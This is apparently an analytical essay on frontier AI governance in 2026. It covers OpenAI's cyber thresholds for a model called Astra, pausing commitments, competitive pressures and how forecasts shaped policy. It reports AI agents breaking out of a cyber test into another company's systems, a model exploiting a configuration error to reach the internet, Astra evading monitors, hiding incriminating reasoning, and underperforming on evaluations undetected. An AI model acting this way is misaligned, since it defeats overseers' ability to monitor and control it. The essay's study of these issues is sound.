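OpenAI first treated a model as High in cyber capability in February 2026. Its policy was to treat a model as having crossed a threshold whenever it could not rule this out. On August 7, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days.

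OpenAI was already dealing with an accident in which its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal cyber test in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe what the company did next. Several of the measures concern reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success.

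| 2026 | Event or finding | Paused or held back | Put in place, restarted or released |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the July break-in | Agents had escaped a cyber test | RL training of the latest models intended for release, for two weeks; running models with code or internet tools in research clusters, until OpenAI had made it safer | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring |
| August 7 | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra | Internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls | Monitoring of all agentic uses of Astra |
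| August 18 | Assessment continues | Largest planned RL run; many Astra workloads | Smaller-scale training and tests |
| August 28 | New requirements for training are in place | Some smaller experimental runs | The large RL run restarts |
| September 1 | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release | Astra's advanced cyber abilities, except for a small group of testers | Plans for a wider release |
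| September 3 | OpenAI releases Astra | Advanced cyber abilities remain restricted | GPT-6 Astra, with monitoring for unauthorised actions |

The evidence for the Critical rating was strong. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and combined them into an attack that took over the computer when the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to give an ordinary user account full control.

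OpenAI was better prepared for outsiders misusing Astra than for Astra misbehaving inside the company. It had been improving its refusals, misuse detectors and account checks with every launch since February. But on August 18 it was still moving research work into more secure environments, and its monitoring had previously missed some training and testing in which models used tools. The 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for Critical models. Only six months separated the first High model from the first sign of a Critical one, so any safeguard that took longer than that to put in place had to be started before a model crossed the High threshold.

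It is hard to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. It continued some Astra training after August 7 and restarted the large run four days before it declared Astra Critical. In its defence, being unable to rule out a capability is weaker than finding it, and the promise requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate standards. OpenAI reports that it had new safety and security requirements in place before restarting, but it wrote those requirements and judged for itself that it met them. The 2025 framework also states that OpenAI expected to update it again before any model reached Critical, yet on August 18 the company was still promising a revision.

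The break-in at Hugging Face exposed a different weakness. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not rated any earlier model above High, so the harm came from models below the level at which the framework requires safeguards throughout development. It also happened during a capability test. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the agents were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could measure their full cyber abilities. An if-then commitment depends on tests like this, so the tests need their own safeguards in place before the results are known.

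### How much protection is enough?

OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but the framework doesn't quantify that standard. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had made the same objection to the 2025 version, arguing that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI didn't specify a level of assurance.

The test results show the difficulty. Faced with attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That cuts failures from 41% to 8.5%, a large improvement. But if an attacker could make 20 independent attempts, the chance that at least one would succeed is

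1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83

or 83%. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including classifiers that look for misuse and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. Nobody outside the company can say from the framework whether the combination meets the standard.

OpenAI tested Sol and Astra with traps that tempted them to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their assigned tasks. Without the usual safeguards, Sol attacked them in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol, because it has more control over its written reasoning and is less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the company's monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI still released Astra on the grounds that it was less likely than Sol to break rules.

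After the release, OpenAI moved towards requiring approval at every stage. On September 20 a model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. A week later, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It has since held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

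Stage-by-stage review reverses the burden of proof in a threshold system. Work stops at each stage until somebody shows that it is safe enough to go on, rather than continuing until a test shows danger. A missed threshold matters less under this approach, but the developer has to go through a review even when the model turns out to be harmless.

### Disputed thresholds and tests at their ceiling

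Developers' thresholds differ substantially, and Mengesha and colleagues report that there is no reliable way to confirm whether a model has crossed one. They compare this with climate negotiations, where disagreement over thresholds can block joint action. Definitions also vary within a single company, as OpenAI uses different ones for different purposes. Its Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risks covered in the document it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

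Whether a threshold applies can depend on small differences in wording. In that second document, a model in Tier 2 for loss of control can "reliably evade detection" when a variety of detection methods are used, including monitoring of its reasoning. Astra sometimes evades OpenAI's monitors when told to. Whether it belongs in Tier 2 depends partly on how often a model must succeed to count as doing so "reliably". OpenAI also describes most of these tiers as exploratory.

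Tests also become too easy for newer models. MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, was meant to be a demanding test of expert knowledge when it appeared in 2020. GPT-3 scored about 43% then, and by 2023 GPT-4 scored 86.4%, close to human experts, according to Sarma and colleagues. METR's time-horizon tasks have hit a similar ceiling. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the training data had included some of the answers, so it built a new version from 20 newer flaws.

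A perfect score can show that a model has reached the level of the hardest questions, but it can't rule out a higher level. Low scores on short tests are not very reassuring either. A model that can solve 14% of a certain kind of task will fail 20 out of 20 with a probability of

0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

or about 5%. A run of 20 failures is therefore compatible with a model that would succeed against one target in seven, which is plenty for an attacker with thousands of targets.

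Models may also do badly on tests on purpose. When OpenAI's testers asked Astra to underperform in evaluations, the monitors did not detect this. The framework's answer is either to find a way of testing that overcomes the deception or to assume the worst plausible score. That rule is sensible, but the worst plausible score for a model this capable may always be above the threshold, in which case the test adds little.

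OpenAI has proposed common, fixed capability limits for AI developers, who would have to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass one, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on December 1. OpenAI would base the limits on perplexity and other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that gives every correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

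A measure like this is less likely than an exam to hit a ceiling, but it reveals little about any particular danger. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between companies and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code that outsiders can't check.

OpenAI has responded to doubts about assessing its own work by giving outsiders access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire can now examine internal models and systems. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run. The company acted under pressure, including a lawsuit in which California alleges 80 incidents of loss of control. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company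 had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

### Competitors who do not wait

A developer that holds a model back may fall behind one that doesn't. OpenAI's framework therefore allows the company to lower its own requirements if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

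Two developers with this clause could not lead each other to weaken their safeguards, because each would have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other's. A third developer without the clause could lead both to weaken theirs to just above its own level. The condition about overall risk should limit how far they go, but each company judges for itself whether it meets that condition.

Anthropic went further when it rewrote its policy in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. It no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead. It argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models.

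An invented example shows what this argument needs. Suppose a careful developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year and a careless one has a 5% chance, independently. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0595

or 5.95%. If the careful developer pauses, its 1% disappears and the total falls to 5%. The pause makes the world more dangerous only if it raises the careless developer's risk above 5.95%, by nearly a fifth. That could happen if the careless company gained customers and staff, or no longer had good safety research to copy. It is a claim about how rivals would respond, and a general statement that competitors won't stop doesn't establish it.

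The obvious objection to Anthropic's change is that a promise to pause matters most when a company has much to lose by pausing. A company with a comfortable lead loses little by waiting, so a promise that applies only when it has such a lead restrains it least in a close race. Mengesha and colleagues criticize voluntary commitments generally on similar grounds, arguing that companies tend to give in to commercial pressure without outside verification and enforcement. The counterargument is that governments might rely on a pledge, so one the company would break under pressure is worse than a weaker one it would keep.

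Both companies have continued to delay some work voluntarily. OpenAI says its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has postponed the early training of new frontier models by six weeks and says the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

They also want governments to remove the disadvantage, but they have proposed different powers. Anthropic favours a testing regime like the US Federal Aviation Administration's, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's June 2026 proposal could not block a release. OpenAI has since called for collective action by developers, backed by government incentives and monitoring. Its latest proposal for capability limits does not specify who would enforce them.

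### Triggers that oblige nobody to act

Sarma and colleagues also recommend that governments adopt triggers, but caution that past AI milestones led to little policy change. Their examples are AI systems that can complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines. A trigger of this kind doesn't commit anybody to a safeguard, so the only result could easily be a new briefing paper.

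The Astra case partly supports their caution. The threshold led OpenAI to restrict work on the model and monitor it more closely. But incidents, rather than test scores, were the immediate causes of the two-week pause in training, which followed a break-in at another company, and the 11-day halt, which followed an escape from a training environment.

A government can make its triggers stronger by deciding the response beforehand. Mengesha and colleagues argue that states need to know, well before a model crosses a threshold, who will act and with what authority, money and expertise. The British official with the rule on model weights could ask Parliament to pass it now, with duties that begin when a public body finds that a company's model has reached a stated level of cyber capability. Companies would then avoid the expense if AI progress slowed, as in "Slow Burn".

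Sarma and colleagues warn that this approach is limited because very fast progress may force the most important decisions before the evidence arrives. The official's rule already has this problem. If rebuilding data centres takes three years and the first High model had triggered it in February 2026, companies would not finish until February 2029, almost two and a half years after Astra. A trigger would suit the parts of the rule that companies can complete in a few months, such as closing high-bandwidth connections out of a data centre. The rebuilding would need a starting date based on a forecast.

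## How forecasts have been cited in public decisions

The official with the rule on model weights is invented, but many real politicians, regulators and executives have cited forecasts or scenarios when facing similar choices. It is much harder to find a decision that would have been different without the forecast. Someone may mention a scenario in a speech without having used it, and a department may consult one in a workshop and then carry on with its original plan.

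### How to tell whether a forecast mattered

Evidence that a forecast influenced a decision has to be indirect, because nobody can rerun the decision without the forecast. The decision-makers must have known of the forecast before they decided, and the case is stronger if their position changed after they learned of it. An accident, an election or a lobbying campaign at the same time could also explain the change. The best evidence is a document or a witness connecting the forecast to the change, such as two drafts of a policy and the minutes of the meeting held between them.

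A citation by itself is weak evidence, because people like to cite forecasts that support what they already want to do. Suppose, with invented figures, that forecasts change one decision in five. Decision-makers cite the forecast in 90% of those cases, but they also cite one in 60% of the other cases, for support. Among the decisions where somebody cites a forecast, the share that the forecast changed is then

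(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

or 27%, only slightly more than the 20% we started with.

### British departments and the government's scenarios

Britain has the clearest record of officials consulting AI scenarios. The Government Office for Science says that departments have used its 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies and explore the effects of AI, and that the scenarios are "in regular demand". The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, adapted them to study the health system. But the foreword and executive summary of the 2026 edition do not mention any policy that a department changed, dropped or brought forward as a result.

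The government's decision to create an institute for testing advanced AI probably didn't depend on the scenarios, though it is the most obvious candidate for a decision that did. The government announced the institute at the November 2023 summit, for which the first scenarios were prepared, but the institute grew out of a taskforce that ministers had announced that April.

The scenarios may have influenced policy even though no example has been named. Officials usually test policies while they are still drafts, so there is little public record of bad ideas dropped in a workshop. But the Government Office for Science wants departments to use its work, so it would have a strong reason to publicize a policy that the scenarios had visibly improved.

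The guidance for departments is unlikely to produce better evidence. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) lists six recommended actions, including testing a plan against each scenario, deciding what to monitor and asking how people elsewhere would read the scenarios, but none is to record what changed. A team could record this in a few minutes by writing down its preferred option before the workshop and comparing it with the option it chooses afterwards.

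The guidance also recommends "backcasting", in which a team picks a future it wants and works backwards to the steps that would bring it about. The scenario then serves as a goal, and it could easily inspire a new policy without anyone having acted on a prediction.

### The European Union's postponed rules

In 2026 the EU postponed the parts of its AI Act that cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. According to an article reposted by SoylentNews, the deadline for standalone systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and the deadline for systems built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

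The European Commission's official reasons for delaying the duties, given in its proposal of November 2025, were practical and did not include a forecast of AI capabilities. The harmonised standards that turn the law's general requirements into technical specifications were not ready. Many member states were late in appointing the authorities that would enforce the law and the bodies that would assess products. If the duties had begun on time, companies would have had to pay for compliance without knowing exactly what it required.

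The Commission did rely on a different kind of expectation, that the standards would be finished. The EU's decision is therefore a deferral argument in which agreed standards are the assumed later development. One premise is strong, because standards clearly make compliance cheaper and more consistent. The expected date was less certain, since the standards bodies had already missed a deadline in 2025, and waiting may also have reduced the pressure on them to finish. To allow for this uncertainty, the Commission proposed that the duties begin 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were available, with latest start dates of December 2027 and August 2028. The duties were eventually moved to those latest dates.

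A delay can be risky even if its supporters never mention AI progress. If METR's time horizon keeps doubling every four months, it will grow 16-fold in 16 months. If it doubles every seven months, it will still grow almost fivefold. Companies may therefore be using far more capable systems by the time the duties begin. The growth in capability matters less for high-risk systems than it would for a rule on model weights, because even a simple program can treat job applicants unfairly. The Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models are separate and began in August 2025.

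SoylentNews instead attributes the delay to pressure from industry. This is compatible with the official explanation, because unfinished standards gave companies a good argument for a delay they already wanted. To separate the two causes, we would need to know whether the EU would have postponed the duties if the standards had been ready.

### Vance and AI 2027

In May 2025 the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo about AI 2027 (*An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat 2025). A few days later he interviewed Vice President Vance in Rome (*JD Vance on his faith and Trump's most controversial policies*, Douthat). Vance told him that he had read Kokotajlo's paper. When Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause.

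Some readers were encouraged that Vance hadn't ruled out a pause, while others concluded that AI 2027 had only strengthened his belief in a race with China. Both readings infer a lot from a short answer. In February 2025, before AI 2027 came out, Vance had told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. By May he treated a pause as an open question, but he was answering a different question, about AI that was already out of control. He did not connect the scenario to any decision. The following January, Fortune (2026) still described the administration's approach as deregulatory.

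### The claim that AGI was not imminent

On August 9, 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives" about AI were wrong. Sacks was then the White House's special adviser on AI and crypto, as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) notes. In the post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints in full, he argued that the pessimists had expected one model to improve itself and leave the others far behind, but that five American companies had models of similar ability and kept overtaking one another. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and claimed that events had effectively disproved the idea of imminent AGI.

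Sacks was right that no company had run away with the lead. But *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast of a rapid takeoff, doesn't predict a superhuman coder until March 2027, so the lack of a takeoff by August 2025 doesn't favor either side. Sacks's observation about competition has also held up well. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan account of a later dispute, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. However, close competition doesn't rule out a takeoff, because several companies can accelerate together. Sacks cautioned that the situation "could change", which makes his claim easier to defend than Krishnan's.

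The timing suggests that these claims were a defense of an existing policy. President Trump had revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety in January 2025 and published a deregulatory plan in July, before GPT-5 came out. Timelines aside, Sacks also opposed safety rules because he feared that governments would use them for censorship and control. Even if he had expected AGI by 2028, he might have wanted the United States to hurry. People who see AI mainly as a race can treat a forecast of early AGI as a reason for fewer safeguards.

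### "Pacing the Frontier"

In late July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). An early version had 1,171 signatories, and the number later passed 1,300. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

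The statement relies on a forecast that AI companies "could be close to automating AI research". It gives no date or probability, and the signatories concede that nobody can easily predict how much automation would speed up progress. The forecast comes from the companies, which know their own research best but also have a commercial interest in making it sound powerful. The article on SoylentNews therefore suggests that the statement may be partly marketing.

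The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all frontier AI development at once, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported this correctly, but ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a story from CNN's wire service, said the staff had urged the government to slow development.

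Developing tools for a slowdown can be justified at a lower probability of harm than actually slowing down. Suppose, with invented figures, that the tools cost 1 to develop and would prevent harm worth 50 if automated research ran out of control. Developing them is worthwhile if the chance of that is above 2%. If an actual slowdown cost 20 and prevented the same harm, the chance would have to be above 40%. People with very different timelines can therefore support developing the tools, a point thezvi makes without figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Fist and Khan take a similar view in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*. They find three claims in the statement: full automation of AI research is close, it would be dangerous, and the option to slow down is a good response. They consider all this uncertain but still recommend preparations that would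 do little harm if the risks proved exaggerated.

The signatories' comments show that they disagree. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but would rather have a planned approach than a panic, The Decoder reports. Leo Gao of OpenAI wants developers to coordinate and slow the race down, according to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. The more than one thousand signatures are good evidence that staff want the option to slow down, but they are not good evidence that staff share a timeline.

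The statement appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so the break-in is a possible explanation for it besides the forecast. Anthropic had argued for an option to slow down in the preceding months, which suggests that expected acceleration was its earlier reason. The break-in seems to have mattered more to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", then said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to prepare.

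Other public appeals that summer had even less visible effect on decisions. CMS's *'We Must Act Now'* (2026) reports that on July 13 more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates called on governments to prepare immediately for an economic transformation that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution. The OECD's *AI's potential futures* uses foresight work to recommend ten policies, from liability rules to safety research, but doesn't name any government that adopted one because of the report.

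### Amodei's essay and the replies

Amodei had complained earlier in the year that politics was too slow for AI. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares politics to Treebeard, a walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. In September, Amodei went further and argued that developers had to slow down.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for the change. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown how badly a swarm of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months (between March and September 2027), a similar but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He gave no probability for this scenario, but thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

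The two reasons depend on each other. The break-in did little economic damage, so it justifies a general slowdown only if later agents will be more capable. Greater capability would be less worrying if agents reliably stayed within their instructions. Neither the forecast nor the incident alone, therefore, explains why Amodei changed his mind.

Amodei also argues in the essay that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Today's models are far more informative, and he believes an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. Like the better reasons for delay discussed earlier, this argument is about learning. It supports delaying a pause, but not delaying the security work or institution-building that companies and governments could have begun in 2023.

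The Anthropic co-founder proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Third, governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he explains that laws take time, so he wanted companies to begin voluntarily.

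Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised similar access for evaluators. Elon Musk replied "Dario is right", which doesn't commit him to any particular policy, as Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios' *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026).

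Zuckerberg and Trump replied about who should control the pace of AI and largely didn't address the forecast of a dangerous swarm within a year. Meta's delay is some evidence that a company can hold back without an agreement, but it doesn't show that one would do so when it could lose the lead by waiting, the situation that worries Amodei.

OpenAI has since given four outside organisations access to its internal models. The essay may have prompted the promise, but Altman said pacing had already been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. The company also had to account for the break-in.

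### Anthropic's two-week wait

In November, Amodei announced Anthropic's own measures. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law that would require risk assessment, audits and embedded evaluators, and set a speed limit on AI that builds AI. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Amodei wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is 14 days and doesn't apply to safety research.

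Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. If each wait delayed the next generation by its full length, the total delays would be

6 × 14 = 84 days

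under Anthropic's rule, and 360 to 540 days under the proposed law. The law would therefore gain roughly 12 to 18 months, within the year or two that Amodei said would be valuable. The voluntary rule would gain 12 weeks. Anthropic does call its rule an experiment and a small first step, and companies working alone have to worry about competitors.

Freedom Bunker quotes the opposite objection from the entrepreneur Brivael Le Pogam, who argued that the plan gives officials a kill switch with no safeguard against their misusing it, and lets established companies write rules that keep out new ones. His objection doesn't depend on timelines, so a better forecast would not settle it.

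Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks in training its next model is the best recorded case of an expectation about AI progress changing a decision. Amodei is in a position to make the decision, and he connects it to the pace of AI rather than to an incident at the company. But this is the company's own account, and his wider argument relies partly on OpenAI's break-in. The delay may also have cost Anthropic less than it seems, since Parekh reports that its shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. Anthropic has promised to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by January, and an extension would be stronger evidence than the announcement.

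### The White House accord

On September 29, about two weeks after dismissing guardrails, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

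Amodei writes that the accord recommended steps similar to his proposal for embedded evaluators. The two overlap, but an auditor who inspects a company's controls may see much less than an evaluator who works inside the company every day. Amodei also has an interest in presenting the accord as support for his plan.

The accord came after Amodei's essay, but much else had happened in between. Another OpenAI model had escaped its training restrictions on September 20, and Trump had met China's president, Xi Jinping. The summit produced a channel for reporting AI incidents, which resembles Amodei's third step. But governments prepare such summits for months, so an essay published about two weeks earlier is unlikely to be the main cause. Trump also had not come to support slowing down. On the day he signed the accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

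### Forecasts for delay and forecasts for action

The table shows how far the public evidence goes in each case.

| Who | Expectation | Used to support | Strongest supported description |
|---|---|---|---|
| British departments | Five possible futures for 2030 | Policy tests | Consulted |
| European Commission | Technical standards will be ready later | Delay | Probably changed the outcome, but not a capability forecast |
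| Vance | AI 2027 | No particular decision | Mentioned |
| Sacks and Krishnan | No runaway AI or imminent AGI | Light regulation | Mentioned |
| Signatories of the July statement | AI research may soon be automated | Tools for a later slowdown | Mentioned |
| Anthropic | AI will improve itself faster | A training delay and a 14-day wait | Changed the outcome, by its own account |

The EU's delay is the only change to binding law in the table, and the official reasons for it did not include a forecast of AI capability. Forecasts cited in support of action have so far led to voluntary measures, mostly by companies that could reverse them. Unlike the invented British official, none of these decision-makers postponed a safeguard because a published scenario described better defences.

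Public citations probably understate how often expectations of slow AI progress delay safeguards. A government has to argue in public for a new safeguard, but it can delay one by doing nothing. If a minister privately assumes that advanced AI is decades away and never asks for a draft law, that assumption may not appear in any document.

Sacks gave no probability that the competitive balance would last, and Amodei gave none for a dangerous swarm by September 2027, so readers can't judge either side's timing. Amodei's range of dates does allow a rough check on lead times. A law that took two years to pass and enforce would come too late for the danger he describes, even if Congress had started on the day he published.
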